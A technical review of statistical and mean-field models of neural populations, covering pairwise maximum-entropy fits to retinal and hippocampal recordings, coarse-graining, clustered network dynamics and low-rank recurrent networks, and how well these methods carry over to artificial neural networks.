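Two neurons can be correlated without being coupled to each other. Suppose neurons A and B are each coupled to C with strength 0.5 but not to each other, and all the biases are zero. Then A and B each have a correlation of tanh(0.5) = 0.46 with C, and 0.46² = 0.21 with each other.

Couplings therefore serve much the same purpose as partial correlations that control for every other recorded neuron. Roudi, Aurell and Hertz (2009), in *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models*, describe an approximation that sets $J_{ij}$ to minus the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance matrix, which is also used to calculate partial correlations. The approximation works only for small groups of neurons and short time bins.

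Like partial correlations, couplings can make two independent neurons appear related if both drive a third. Unrecorded neurons can also create couplings. When Roudi, Aurell and Hertz fitted the model to simulated cortical networks, they found no obvious relation between the couplings and the simulated synapses. The model also gives each pair a single undirected coupling, whereas a synapse carries signals in one direction.

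### Forty cells in a salamander's retina

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues applied the model to ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They recorded 40 of these cells in a salamander retina exposed to a film of natural scenes, and divided the recordings into 20-millisecond bins.

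Ninety percent of the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.1, so treating any two cells as independent would be nearly right, but the same assumption was badly wrong for the whole group. If the cells were independent, ten of them would fire in the same time bin about once every three weeks. In the recording, this happened several times a minute, about 100,000 times as often.

As with Fisher information, weak correlations add up over many pairs. If every pair among 40 equally variable cells has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the number of active cells is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95 times what it would be if the cells were independent. The probability of rare events, such as ten cells firing at once, changes far more than the variance does.

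To test whether pairs were enough, Schneidman and colleagues fitted the model to groups of ten cells, for which they had enough data to measure the probability of every pattern. The model has 55 parameters for ten cells: ten biases and 45 couplings. They measured the fraction of the correlation structure that it captured as

$$\frac{S_{\text{ind}}-S_{\text{pair}}}{S_{\text{ind}}-S_{\text{true}}}$$

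where the three entropies are those of independent cells, the pairwise model and the real data. If these were 4, 3.1 and 3 bits, for example, the model would capture 0.9/1 = 90 percent. That is about what the researchers found. They had similar results with guinea pig retinas and with cortical neurons grown in a dish.

Another model assumed that each cell responded to the film independently, so that all the correlations came from the film. It needed about 10,000 parameters, because every cell had its own firing rate at each moment, but it captured less of the structure than the pairwise model in 232 of 250 groups of cells.

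Correlation and coupling can differ in real cells. In one example, two cells had a correlation of 0.11 but a coupling of only −0.02, because both had strong couplings with a third cell. Another pair had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation, because their couplings with a third cell had opposite signs and cancelled the effect of their direct coupling.

### Why ten cells may be too easy a test

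A good fit to ten cells may say little about a larger population, as Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed. Let $\Delta$ be the fraction of the structure that the model misses, $N$ the number of neurons and $p$ the average probability that a neuron fires in a bin. When $Np$ is much smaller than 1,

$$\Delta \approx g\,(N-2)\,p$$

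where $g$ depends on the correlations but not on $N$ or $p$. The model therefore fits small groups well whatever the true distribution is.

This happens because most bins contain no spikes, some contain one and a few contain two. The model matches how often each neuron and each pair fires, so its errors can show up only in bins with three or more active neurons, which are very rare. In the ten-cell groups from the retina, $Np$ was about 0.35, and independent cells with that firing rate would produce three or more spikes in only 0.4 percent of bins.

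Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham concluded that researchers need groups much larger than $1/p$, which is about 29 cells for the retina data. Shorter bins improve the fit by reducing $p$, but they also make neighbouring bins more dependent on each other, which the model ignores.

They made an exception for populations in which only neighbouring cells are coupled. The relevant quantity is then the number of neighbours multiplied by $p$, which stays the same as the population grows. Roudi, Aurell and Hertz report that a model of this kind missed only 1 to 2 percent of the structure in groups of up to 100 cells in primate retinas. The retinas received either no stimulus or random flicker, neither of which produces the long-range correlations of natural scenes.

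*On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) found that pairwise models also approximate random networks with strong interactions surprisingly well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the neurons interact only in pairs.

### What happened in larger populations

Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons*, returned to the salamander retina with better electrodes and fitted the pairwise model to groups of up to 120 cells. With 40 cells, the model already mispredicted how often many cells fired at once. With 100 cells, its probability that all of them were silent was wrong by nearly a factor of three. This error is tiny compared with the independent model's, but much larger than the measurement error.

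Adding a term for every set of three cells would have required about 162,000 extra parameters. Tkačik and colleagues instead required the model to match the probability that any given number of cells fired together. This "K-pairwise" model adds only about 100 parameters to the original 5,050. It roughly halved the error in predicting correlations among three cells, even though the number of cells firing does not identify which ones fired. The improvement was not due to overfitting, because the models were fitted to 90 percent of the film's repeats and described the other 10 percent equally well.

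The errors in three-cell predictions did not grow as the researchers included more cells. Tkačik and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer cells were left unrecorded. An unrecorded neuron coupled to three recorded ones can create a higher-order correlation among them, even when every coupling in the full network is pairwise.

Recordings from the mouse hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation and memory, fit this explanation. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) reviews an experiment in which researchers fitted the ordinary pairwise model to groups of 100 cells. The model worked very well when the cells came from a circle with a radius of 0.07 millimetres, but failed when they came from a circle with a radius of 0.22 millimetres. The researchers had chosen groups with nearly identical distributions of correlations, so the good fits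 to dense groups were not an automatic result of rare firing and weak correlations.

The model can also help find groups of neurons. In one study of the prefrontal cortex that Meshulam and Bialek describe, researchers raised the bias of every neuron in a fitted model by the same amount, and some sets of neurons became active together much more than the rest. In the real recordings, these sets also stayed active together for relatively long periods, as a cell assembly should. The researchers did not raise the activity of the real neurons, so the study shows that the groups exist in the data but not that they would respond as the model predicts.

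### Merging the most correlated neurons

Fitting a coupling for every pair becomes impractical with thousands of neurons. Coarse-graining avoids this by merging neurons in steps:

1. Find the two most correlated neurons and pair them. Do the same with the remaining neurons until every neuron has a partner.
2. Add up the activities in each pair, which halves the number of variables.
3. Calculate the correlations between these sums and repeat.

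After eight rounds, each variable is the total activity of 256 neurons. Unlike the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the best division, this procedure makes all the clusters in a round the same size. Researchers then look at how the clusters' behaviour changes as they grow.

In physics, this approach belongs to the renormalisation group, a set of methods for working out which details still matter at larger scales. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) first applied it to the mouse hippocampus. The results followed two simple formulas for clusters of $K$ neurons:

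$$\text{variance} \propto K^{1.4}, \qquad P(\text{all silent}) = e^{-aK^{0.88}}$$

For independent neurons, both exponents would be 1. The table shows the effect of the difference if a single neuron has a variance of 1 and is silent in 98 percent of bins.

| Neurons in cluster | Variance if independent | Variance with exponent 1.4 | Variance if identical | All silent if independent | All silent with exponent 0.88 |
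|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 16 | 16 | 49 | 256 | 72% | 79% |
| 256 | 256 | 2,353 | 65,536 | 0.6% | 7% |

With an exponent of 1.4, each doubling of cluster size multiplies the variance by 2.64. If two clusters have equal variances and a correlation of $r$, the variance of their sum is 2(1 + $r$) times the variance of either cluster, so $r$ must be about 0.32 at every step. Partner clusters of 128 neurons are therefore about as strongly correlated as individual partner neurons.

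If the population consisted of separate groups of 16 neurons, the variance would rise steeply until cluster size reached 16, and then only in proportion to size. In the hippocampus data, the variance followed the same line without bending while cluster size grew more than a hundredfold. The recorded population therefore contains groups of correlated neurons at every size, and no size stands out as the natural one for clusters.

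The distribution of activity across clusters also settled into a fixed shape that was not a bell curve, whereas adding up the activity of weakly correlated neurons should eventually produce one. Meshulam and Bialek report that the silence exponent varied by only about 0.015 between three mice. Other researchers found similar scaling in 16 areas of the mouse brain, and the variance followed a power law in worms, fruit flies, zebrafish and macaques.

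### Shared hidden inputs

One interpretation is that these networks operate near a critical point, where fluctuations of all sizes occur, as in a magnet about to become ordered. The rival explanation is that the neurons respond separately to shared inputs that nobody recorded, without influencing one another. According to Meshulam and Bialek, a 2021 shared-input model reproduced some of the scaling.

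They object that the scaling in such models is only approximate, and that the models don't explain why different animals should have the same exponents. They also tested whether the shared input could simply be the mouse's position, since many hippocampal cells fire only when the mouse is in a particular place. But a model in which each cell responded independently to position had a bend at clusters of about 18 cells, which the real data did not have.

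This rules out position as the only shared input, but there could still be several unknown ones. Both authors helped to develop the coarse-graining method, so they aren't neutral judges. They acknowledge that scaling in the variance alone is weak evidence, because a simulated process away from its critical point can show it too. The final shape of the distribution was a better test in that simulation, because it became a bell curve everywhere except at the critical point.

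Meshulam and Bialek show that the pairwise model's formula can be rewritten exactly as a model of neurons that respond independently to fluctuating hidden inputs. Fitting the pairwise model to activity patterns from single moments therefore can't show whether the neurons interact either.

### Binary models and artificial units

The pairwise model is exact for some artificial networks. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) showed that a maximum entropy model recovers the true biases and weights of Ising models. Ising models are equivalent to Boltzmann machines and to Hopfield networks with random noise, two early designs in which units are either on or off and each connection has the same weight in both directions.

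The model is less useful for modern networks because their units have graded activity. For graded values, the highest-entropy distribution with given averages and covariances is a multivariate Gaussian, and fitting it would add no information to the covariance matrix that a researcher already has. ePAIRS uses this Gaussian as its null model, and ICA looks for departures from it in real activity.

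A researcher could convert each unit's activity to on or off, for example by counting any value above zero as on, though this would treat activities of 0.01 and 10 as the same. The result would still be a demanding test of a pairwise model, because a layer of 512 units with half of them on has an $Np$ of 256, far above the range in which good fits are automatic.

A pairwise model of a whole language model would also be too large to be practical. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million units, so a pairwise model of all of them would need nearly 900 billion parameters, over thirty times the language model's own 27 billion. Researchers would have to study small groups of units instead, which brings back the problem of hidden units.

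A statistical model is also less necessary when the mechanism is known. In the retina, the model can predict one cell's activity from the others' without any knowledge of the wiring, but in an artificial network the weights and the input already determine every unit's activity exactly. Two units in the same layer of a network without feedback don't influence each other, so any coupling between them must come from shared inputs or from how the researcher chose the other units.

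Coarse-graining is easier to transfer because it needs only correlations and works with graded activity. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of it to study grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training data. It merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and summarises the interactions with two numbers before merging and two after. It then uses 65 combinations of training time and weight penalty to estimate how merging changes those numbers. The paper studies the transition during training rather than which units belong together. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), a proposal to base interpretability on renormalisation, suggests that merging units in steps may be useful in some machine-learning settings.

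A researcher would have to standardise the units before applying the hippocampus procedure to a trained network, and the silence measure makes sense only for units that are often exactly zero. Always choosing the most correlated partner also inflates the result. With 1,000 unrelated units and 10,000 inputs, a unit's best partner will correlate with it at about 0.03 by chance, which raises the variance exponent from 1 to about 1.05 in the first round.

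The question of shared inputs would be much easier to settle in an artificial network than in a brain, because the researcher has a complete record of the inputs. Running the same images through a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of any scaling comes from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

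## Models that replace each cluster with one variable

Coarse-graining shows how much the total activity of a cluster varies, but not how one cluster's activity affects another's. Cluster-level models describe these effects with one equation per cluster, and take much less computing than simulating every neuron. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a spiking model of one human hemisphere that needs about 200 core-hours to simulate 10 seconds of activity.

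### One equation per cluster

Suppose that each neuron's activity moves towards a level set by its total input:

$$\tau\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + f\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}r_j + F\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $F$ is the input from outside the network, and $f$ is the activation function. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly activity changes. A network of 5,000 neurons has 5,000 of these equations.

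Now suppose that a neuron in cluster $b$ connects to a neuron in cluster $a$ with probability $p_{ab}$ and strength $J_{ab}$. If cluster $b$ has $N_b$ neurons with an average activity of $r_b$, each neuron in cluster $a$ receives an input of about $N_b\,p_{ab}J_{ab}r_b$ from it. All the members of cluster $a$ then receive nearly the same input, so one equation can describe them:

$$\tau\frac{dr_a}{dt} = -r_a + f\Big(\sum_b W_{ab}r_b + F_a\Big), \qquad W_{ab} = N_b\,p_{ab}J_{ab}$$

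With 50 clusters of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons, the 5,000 equations become 51.

Replacing each cluster with one variable works best when clusters are large, individual connections are weak and the members of a cluster are similar. If cluster $b$ has 100 neurons and the connection probability is 0.2, a neuron in cluster $a$ receives 20 connections from $b$ on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so its input typically differs from the average by about 20 percent. With 10,000 neurons and connections a hundredth as strong, the average input is the same but the typical difference is only 2 percent. The neurons' fluctuations must also be largely independent, because shared fluctuations don't average out.

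*Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* sets out an early model with one variable for excitatory neurons and one for inhibitory neurons. Bossard and colleagues explain that researchers choose the activation functions and weights of such models directly, which makes them hard to relate to real cells. For other models, researchers derive the population equations from spiking neurons. For one idealised type of neuron, two equations describe an infinitely large population exactly. La Camera (2021) notes in *The mean field approach for populations of spiking neurons* that the variables are typically the firing rates of homogeneous subgroups.

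### Two competing clusters

Here is a model of two clusters that excite themselves and suppress each other:

$$x_1' = -x_1 + \tanh(w x_1 - v x_2), \qquad x_2' = -x_2 + \tanh(w x_2 - v x_1)$$

Activity is measured from a baseline, so a negative value means a cluster is less active than usual. The weight $w$ is the strength of self-excitation and $v$ is the strength of suppression.

Near the baseline, tanh barely changes its input. The difference between the clusters, $D = x_1 - x_2$, and their sum, $S = x_1 + x_2$, then follow separate equations:

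$$D' = (w+v-1)\,D, \qquad S' = (w-v-1)\,S$$

With $w = 1.2$ and $v = 0.8$, these become $D' = D$ and $S' = -0.6S$. Any small difference between the clusters grows until tanh levels off, while their sum returns to zero. The cluster that starts with the higher value ends up at $a$ and the other at $-a$, where $a = \tanh(2a)$, or about 0.96.

With $w = 0.5$ and $v = 0.3$, the equations become $D' = -0.2D$ and $S' = -0.8S$, so both clusters return to rest. The difference takes four times as long to fade as the sum, so the network briefly retains a trace of which cluster had been more active. The closer $w + v$ is to 1, the longer this trace lasts.

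Neuroscientists use similar equations to model choices. *Cognitive mechanisms of learning in sequential decision-making under uncertainty* models two populations, one that responds to a stimulus on the left and one that responds to a stimulus on the right, and includes random noise in each equation. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* (Roxin and Ledberg, 2008) showed that models of this type can generally be reduced further, to a single equation. In the example above, the sum soon dies away, so the equation only has to describe the difference.

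### Slow switching between clusters

Litwin-Kumar and Doiron (2012) used clusters to explain why neurons in the cortex respond so differently from trial to trial. They simulated 4,000 excitatory neurons in 50 clusters of 80, and 1,000 unclustered inhibitory neurons. Two excitatory neurons were 2.5 times as likely to be connected if they belonged to the same cluster.

Each excitatory neuron received about 800 excitatory connections, 38 of them from its own cluster. In a uniform network, 16 would have come from those same neurons, so clustering required rewiring only about 3 percent of the connections. But connections within a cluster were also 1.9 times as strong, so at equal firing rates a neuron received about 4.5 times as much excitation from its own cluster as it would have in the uniform network.

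In the clustered network, whole clusters switched at random between low and high firing rates. The researchers measured the resulting variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count across trials divided by its mean. This ratio is 1 when spikes occur at random at a constant rate.

| | Uniform network | Clustered network |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
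| Average Fano factor | 0.78 | 1.4 |
| Average correlation, all pairs | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Average correlation, pairs in the same cluster | No clusters | 0.13 |

Only 2 percent of pairs were in the same cluster, so averaging the correlations over all pairs would have hidden the clusters.

In *Balanced neural architecture and the idling brain*, Doiron and Litwin-Kumar (2014) explain how so few connections can have a large effect. If a neuron receives $K$ excitatory connections, each of strength about $1/\sqrt{K}$, their total effect is about $\sqrt{K}$, or 28 for 800 connections. Inhibition cancels nearly all of this, leaving a net input of about 1. Around 30 connections from the neuron's own cluster also add up to about 1, so they can change its firing rate considerably.

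To explain the switching, Litwin-Kumar and Doiron analysed a simplified network with a single cluster. When the clustering was strong enough, the cluster's average activity had two stable levels, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. The average time before it leaves a valley is roughly

$$T \propto e^{k\,\Delta U/D}$$

where $\Delta U$ is the depth of the valley, $D$ is the strength of the random fluctuations in average activity, and $k$ is a constant. The fluctuations exist because the cluster has a limited number of neurons. If the neurons were independent and nothing else changed, doubling the size of the cluster would halve $D$ and double the exponent. A wait proportional to $e^5$, or about 150, would become one proportional to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In the deterministic two-cluster equations above, the winner never changes.

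A stimulus can stop the switching. When the researchers stimulated 5 of the 50 clusters for 400 milliseconds, those clusters became highly active and inhibition kept the others quiet. The Fano factor fell from above 1 to slightly below 1, even among neurons not stimulated. Experiments have found similar reductions in many areas of the cortex. Doiron and Litwin-Kumar later found that stimulating the same number of neurons scattered across clusters did not reduce variability, so the stimulus has to match the clusters.

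High variability that falls during a stimulus also appeared in networks arranged as a ring or a chain, so it is consistent with clusters but does not show that a brain area has them.

### Saturation and clustered inhibition

Clusters with strong self-excitation can become unrealistically active. Rost, Deger and Nawrot (2017), in *Winnerless competition in clustered balanced networks*, examined this in a network of on-off neurons with 20 excitatory clusters, using one equation for each cluster and one for the inhibitory neurons. As they strengthened the clusters, the active ones soon approached the maximum possible activity. The active and inactive levels were then so far apart that switching between them was difficult.

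Strengthening inhibition everywhere did not solve the problem. When one cluster out of twenty becomes active, total inhibition rises too little to offset that cluster's self-excitation. Rost and colleagues therefore gave each excitatory cluster its own group of inhibitory neurons. When the clustering of inhibition was three quarters as strong as that of excitation, the equations predicted that active clusters would stay below about 70 percent of maximum activity. In simulations, clusters switched on and off over a much wider range of connection strengths. Making the two kinds of clustering equally strong removed the active states.

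The same group then tested the idea with spiking neurons in *Spiking attractor model of motor cortex* (Rostami, Rost and colleagues, 2024). Purely excitatory clusters switched only within a narrow range of connection strengths, and an active cluster fired at almost 90 spikes per second with unusually regular timing. Adding inhibitory clusters lowered this rate and kept the timing irregular.

They compared both networks with recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys preparing to reach for a target. When the target appeared, the monkeys' neurons became less variable from trial to trial, but their spike timing within a trial stayed just as irregular. The network with inhibitory clusters reproduced both results. In the network without them, spike timing became more regular during a stimulus, and a weak stimulus could increase the variability between trials.

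Unequal cluster sizes cause a related problem, because $W_{ab}$ grows with the number of neurons in cluster $b$. *Excitation-inhibition balance in cortical networks with heterogeneous cluster sizes and its applications* (Chakraborty and Morrison, 2025) used clusters of very different sizes in Litwin-Kumar and Doiron's network. The largest became hyperactive and suppressed most of the others. Dividing the strength of a large cluster's outgoing connections by its size restored the balance but also stopped clusters from becoming active spontaneously. Only a partial correction preserved spontaneous activation.

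### Arousal and hearing

*Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains optimal coding at moderate arousal in auditory cortex* (Papadopoulos, Jo and colleagues, 2024) used a cluster-level model to explain why animals often perform best when moderately aroused. The researchers played five tones to mice while recording neurons in the auditory cortex, and used pupil size to measure arousal. A classifier identified the tones from the neurons' activity most accurately at intermediate pupil sizes.

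Arousal raised the firing rates of some neurons and lowered those of a similar number of others. The model therefore represents higher arousal as background input that varies more across the excitatory neurons, with the same average. As this variation increased, accuracy in a clustered network rose and then fell, as it did in the mice with increasing arousal, while accuracy in a uniform network only fell.

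A version of the model reduced to two clusters showed how arousal affects responses to tones. At low arousal, a high barrier separated the states in which one cluster or the other was active, so clusters switched slowly and a tone often failed to activate the right ones. Moderate arousal lowered the barrier. At high arousal, the two states merged, and active clusters barely differed from inactive ones.

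The two-cluster example above shows how uneven input can have this effect. Keep $w = 1.2$ and $v = 0.8$, but give half the neurons in each cluster an extra input of 1 and the other half an extra input of −1. The average response of a cluster is now

$$g(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(u+1)+\tanh(u-1)\right]$$

where $u$ is the input from the two clusters. Near the baseline, this function rises only 0.42 times as steeply as tanh. The difference between the clusters therefore follows $D' = (2 \times 0.42 - 1)D = -0.16D$, and it fades instead of growing. The winning states also disappear, although the average background input hasn't changed.

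The model also predicted that neurons would become less variable as arousal increased, which the recordings confirmed. But its equations matched the simulations only qualitatively, and they needed stronger connections within clusters than the simulations did. The model supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that the mouse cortex is at such a transition.

### Predicting cycles from links

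All the networks so far settle into states or switch between them. In *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks*, Lienkaemper and Ocker (2025) showed that links between clusters can also produce repeating cycles and chaos. They reduced a spiking network to a threshold-linear model, in which activity is proportional to input above zero and absent below it:

$$x_a' = -x_a + \max\Big(0,\; 1 + \sum_{b\ne a}W_{ab}x_b\Big)$$

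The weight $W_{ab}$ is $-1+\varepsilon$ if there is a link from cluster $b$ to cluster $a$, and $-1-\delta$ if there isn't. Both values are negative because the clusters share inhibition that outweighs the excitation between them, so a link only weakens the suppression. The reduction also requires each cluster's self-excitation to exactly cancel the inhibition it causes in itself, so $W_{aa}$ is zero.

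If $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the weights are −0.75 with a link and −1.5 without one. Two clusters then behave as follows:

| Links | Final activity |
|---|---|
| None | One cluster at 1, the other silent |
| Both ways | Both clusters at 0.57 |
| From A to B only | B at 1, A silent |

A one-way link therefore passes activity from one cluster to the next. If three clusters form a ring, with links from A to B, B to C and C back to A, each one takes over from the one before and the cycle never ends. All three could stay balanced at 0.31, but any small disturbance would start the cycle.

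Mathematicians have proved that if every link runs both ways, the network always settles into a stable state. The clusters active in that state all link to one another, and no other cluster links to all of them. They have also proved that there are no stable states if no link runs both ways and every cluster has at least one outgoing link. Because total activity stays within fixed limits, the clusters' activity must then keep changing.

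Lienkaemper and Ocker used such rules to design spiking networks with cycles and chaotic activity. The links can show that a network won't settle, but predicting exactly what it will do instead still relies mostly on rules of thumb. The derivation also assumes very large clusters and very fast inhibition. In the three-cluster ring, the cycle survived until inhibition was about 6.5 times as slow as excitation, but once it was about 2.4 times as slow, the network could also enter a rhythm in which all three clusters rose and fell together.

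### What averaging hides

Averaging the activity of a cluster's units can discard information. Suppose that the units prefer different directions, spread evenly around a circle, and jointly store one direction. Changing the stored direction changes which units are most active but leaves the average the same. A model with one variable for the cluster would show that the cluster was active but not which direction it stored. Driscoll and colleagues' direction-memory clusters could have this problem, because task variance does not depend on which direction a unit prefers.

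Averaging also hides correlations between the neurons in a cluster, although even weak correlations can make the average of a large cluster much noisier than if the neurons were independent.

Some models include equations for fluctuations around the average activity, but these are easy to get wrong. Bossard and colleagues found that one set, which later models reused, evaluated a term at the average activity when it should have averaged the term over all likely levels of activity. Correcting this changed the predicted size of the fluctuations and the conditions under which they stay stable, but not the form of the equation for average activity.

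One average is often not enough to describe a population of real neurons. According to *Extended mean-field theories for networks of real neurons* (2025), recorded populations do not fit the simplest model, which uses only their total activity. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) describes them well with several weighted combinations of the neurons' activity. Each neuron can contribute to more than one combination, so the combinations don't divide the population into clusters.

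### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent artificial networks suit this kind of reduction because the same weights act on the same units at every step. A researcher can calculate the cluster-level weights by adding up the weights each unit receives from a cluster and averaging the totals over the receiving cluster. In brain research, the weights are usually unknown. *Parameter and hidden-state inference in mean-field models from partial observations* (2026), for example, develops ways to estimate a reduced model's parameters and hidden variables from a single signal.

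The reduction is exact if, within each cluster, all units have the same total weight from each cluster, the same outside input and the same starting activity, because their activity then stays identical. For example, suppose one unit in cluster A has weights of 0.3 and 0.7 from the two units in cluster B, and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both totals are 1, so the two units in A receive the same input from B when the units in B are equally active.

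There is no reason to expect trained networks to meet these conditions exactly, and networks with highly correlated units may not even come close. A direct test would be to replace the weights between each pair of clusters with their average and see whether the network can still do its task. Networks whose clusters consist of near-copies would be the most likely to pass. Lange and colleagues suspect that networks trained with dropout have clusters of this kind.

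In the closest recent work on trained networks, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) reduced several recurrent networks used in neuroscience to models with far fewer variables. They looked for low-dimensional surfaces that a network's activity is drawn towards and described how that activity moves along them, rather than averaging over clusters. A position on such a surface can depend on every unit, so the method can keep information that a cluster average would lose, but it doesn't show which units work together. Low-rank networks and latent circuits also use weighted combinations of units.

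In a transformer, activity passes through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. In GPT-2 small, for example, the activity at a given position changes 12 times under 12 different sets of weights and then stops. No fixed $W$ acts repeatedly, so the network lacks the stable states and cycles these equations describe. Attention adds another difficulty because it makes the strength of the connection between two positions depend on the text.

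Language models feed their output back when they generate text, but only as one chosen token at a time. Each token adds a new position to the text instead of updating the activity at earlier positions. A researcher could still average the weights between clusters in successive layers to get a smaller network that also runs once from input to output. This network would be inaccurate if the members of a cluster received very different inputs. For example, if two units replace negative values with zero and receive inputs of 2 and −2, their average output is 1, but a single unit given their average input would output 0.

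## Fitting a small circuit to a large trained network

Averaging over clusters can lose information, so neuroscientists have also developed small models in which each variable is a weighted combination of many units. Some neuroscientists study large networks whose weights guarantee that a few such variables describe all the activity. Others fit a small circuit to the activity of an ordinary trained network.

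### Low-rank networks

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied recurrent networks whose weights have a simple underlying structure. In the simplest case, two lists of numbers, $m$ and $n$, determine every weight. Each list has one entry per unit, and the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{m_i n_j}{N}$$

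where $N$ is the number of units. A matrix of this form has rank one. A network of 1,000 units has a million weights, but here 2,000 numbers determine all of them.

Let $v_i$ be the total input to unit $i$ and $\tanh(v_i)$ its activity. With no outside input, the network follows

$$v_i' = -v_i + m_i\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\tanh(v_j)\right)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every unit. The connections can therefore only drive the units in proportion to $m$, and any other pattern fades. What remains is $v_i = \kappa m_i$, and one equation for $\kappa$ describes the whole network:

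$$\kappa' = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\tanh(\kappa m_j)$$

Suppose that $m$ is 1 for half the units and −1 for the other half, and that every entry of $n$ is twice the matching entry of $m$. The equation becomes $\kappa' = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa$, which has stable states at about 1.92 and −1.92, so the network can store one of two options. If the entries of $n$ are half those of $m$, $\kappa$ always returns to zero. The two stable states appear when the average of $m_i n_i$ passes 1.

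Adding pairs of lists raises the rank. A network with $R$ pairs needs $R$ variables, plus one for each outside input. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also added random weights to this structure. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, an input made some units more active and others less active, while the activity of others rose and fell. But on average, the population's activity stayed close to a plane defined by $m$ and the input pattern. They also found that rank two was enough for a task in which the correct response depends on context.

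### Populations in connection space

The rank of a network sets the number of variables, but how its units are distributed also limits what it can do. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) describes each unit by its entries in all the connection and input lists. In a rank-one network with two stimuli, each unit has four numbers, so the network is a cloud of points in four-dimensional space. A population is a set of units whose points come from the same multivariate Gaussian.

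Two populations can have the same centre and differ only in how their numbers vary together. In one population, units with a large entry in $n$ might also receive a strong input from stimulus A, while in the other the two numbers might be unrelated. K-means would have trouble separating these populations because it assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre.

Populations matter because a network can change how strongly each one responds. A unit's gain is the slope of its activation function at its current input. For tanh, the gain is 1 at an input of 0 and only 0.07 at an input of 2. For populations centred on zero, Beiran and colleagues show that a stimulus $I$ affects $\kappa$ with a strength of

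$$\tilde\sigma_{nI} = \sum_p \alpha_p\,\sigma^{(p)}_{nI}\,g_p$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the fraction of units in population $p$, $\sigma^{(p)}_{nI}$ is the covariance between their entries in $n$ and in the stimulus list, and $g_p$ is their average gain.

Suppose that two populations each contain half the units. The covariance is 2 for stimulus A in population 1 and for stimulus B in population 2, and zero otherwise. If a context cue adds an input of 2 to every unit in population 2, small stimuli have these effects:

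| | Strength of stimulus A | Strength of stimulus B |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1 | 1 |
| Cue to population 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| One mixed population, same cue to all units | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With two populations, the network can ignore B and still respond to A. With one, the cue weakens both stimuli equally.

Beiran and colleagues found that a network with a single population centred on zero can have at most two stable states, whatever its rank. With enough populations, a rank-$R$ network can approximate almost any behaviour of $R$ variables.

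### Which tasks need several populations

In *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues used this idea to find out which tasks require separate populations. They trained networks of the lowest rank that could do each task and fitted one or more Gaussians to the resulting cloud of units. They drew new units at random from the fitted Gaussians and tested whether a network made of these units could do the task. Drawing from a single Gaussian keeps the overall statistics of the connections but removes any division into populations.

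| Task | Minimum rank | Minimum populations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a noisy stimulus | 1 | 1 |
| Combine evidence from two senses | 1 | 1 |
| Compare two stimuli separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Judge one of two stimuli, depending on context | 1 | 2 |
| Report whether two stimuli separated by a delay match | 2 | 2 |

They also report that a task with $n$ contexts needs $n$ populations. In *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, Márton, Zhou and Rajan suggest that differences between tasks could explain some of the disagreement about whether neurons form types. One group of researchers found no types in the parietal cortex of animals combining evidence from several senses, while another found them in the frontal cortex of rats discriminating odours.

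Dubreuil and colleagues found that populations in connection space don't always appear as clusters in the units' responses to task variables. Switching off chosen populations did reveal the structure in the connections. A researcher who clusters an artificial network's units only by their activity could therefore miss populations that the network needs.

In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) looked for such populations in rats. The rats heard sounds that varied in pitch and location, and had to respond to only one feature in each block of trials. Neurons in the auditory cortex encoded both features, but the relevant one also produced activity in an additional direction.

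A rank-one network trained on a similar task did the same. When the researchers redrew its connections, it needed at least three populations to perform well. Two of them each passed on one stimulus in one context, and the third showed no change in gain. The numbers in the table above therefore depend on the details of the task and the network.

Researchers can't measure gain directly from ordinary recordings, so Barbosa and colleagues used the network to find a substitute. Its two gating populations fired less before the stimulus in the context where they passed it on, because less active units had higher gain. The researchers then used this pattern to look for populations in the rats' auditory cortex and found a similar structure. This supports the model, but recordings alone don't show that the rats' choices depended on these populations.

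Low-rank networks can also be fitted directly to noisy recordings. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model that includes random fluctuations in its few variables. In a test on data from a known rank-two network, the method recovered the network's rhythm and noise level.

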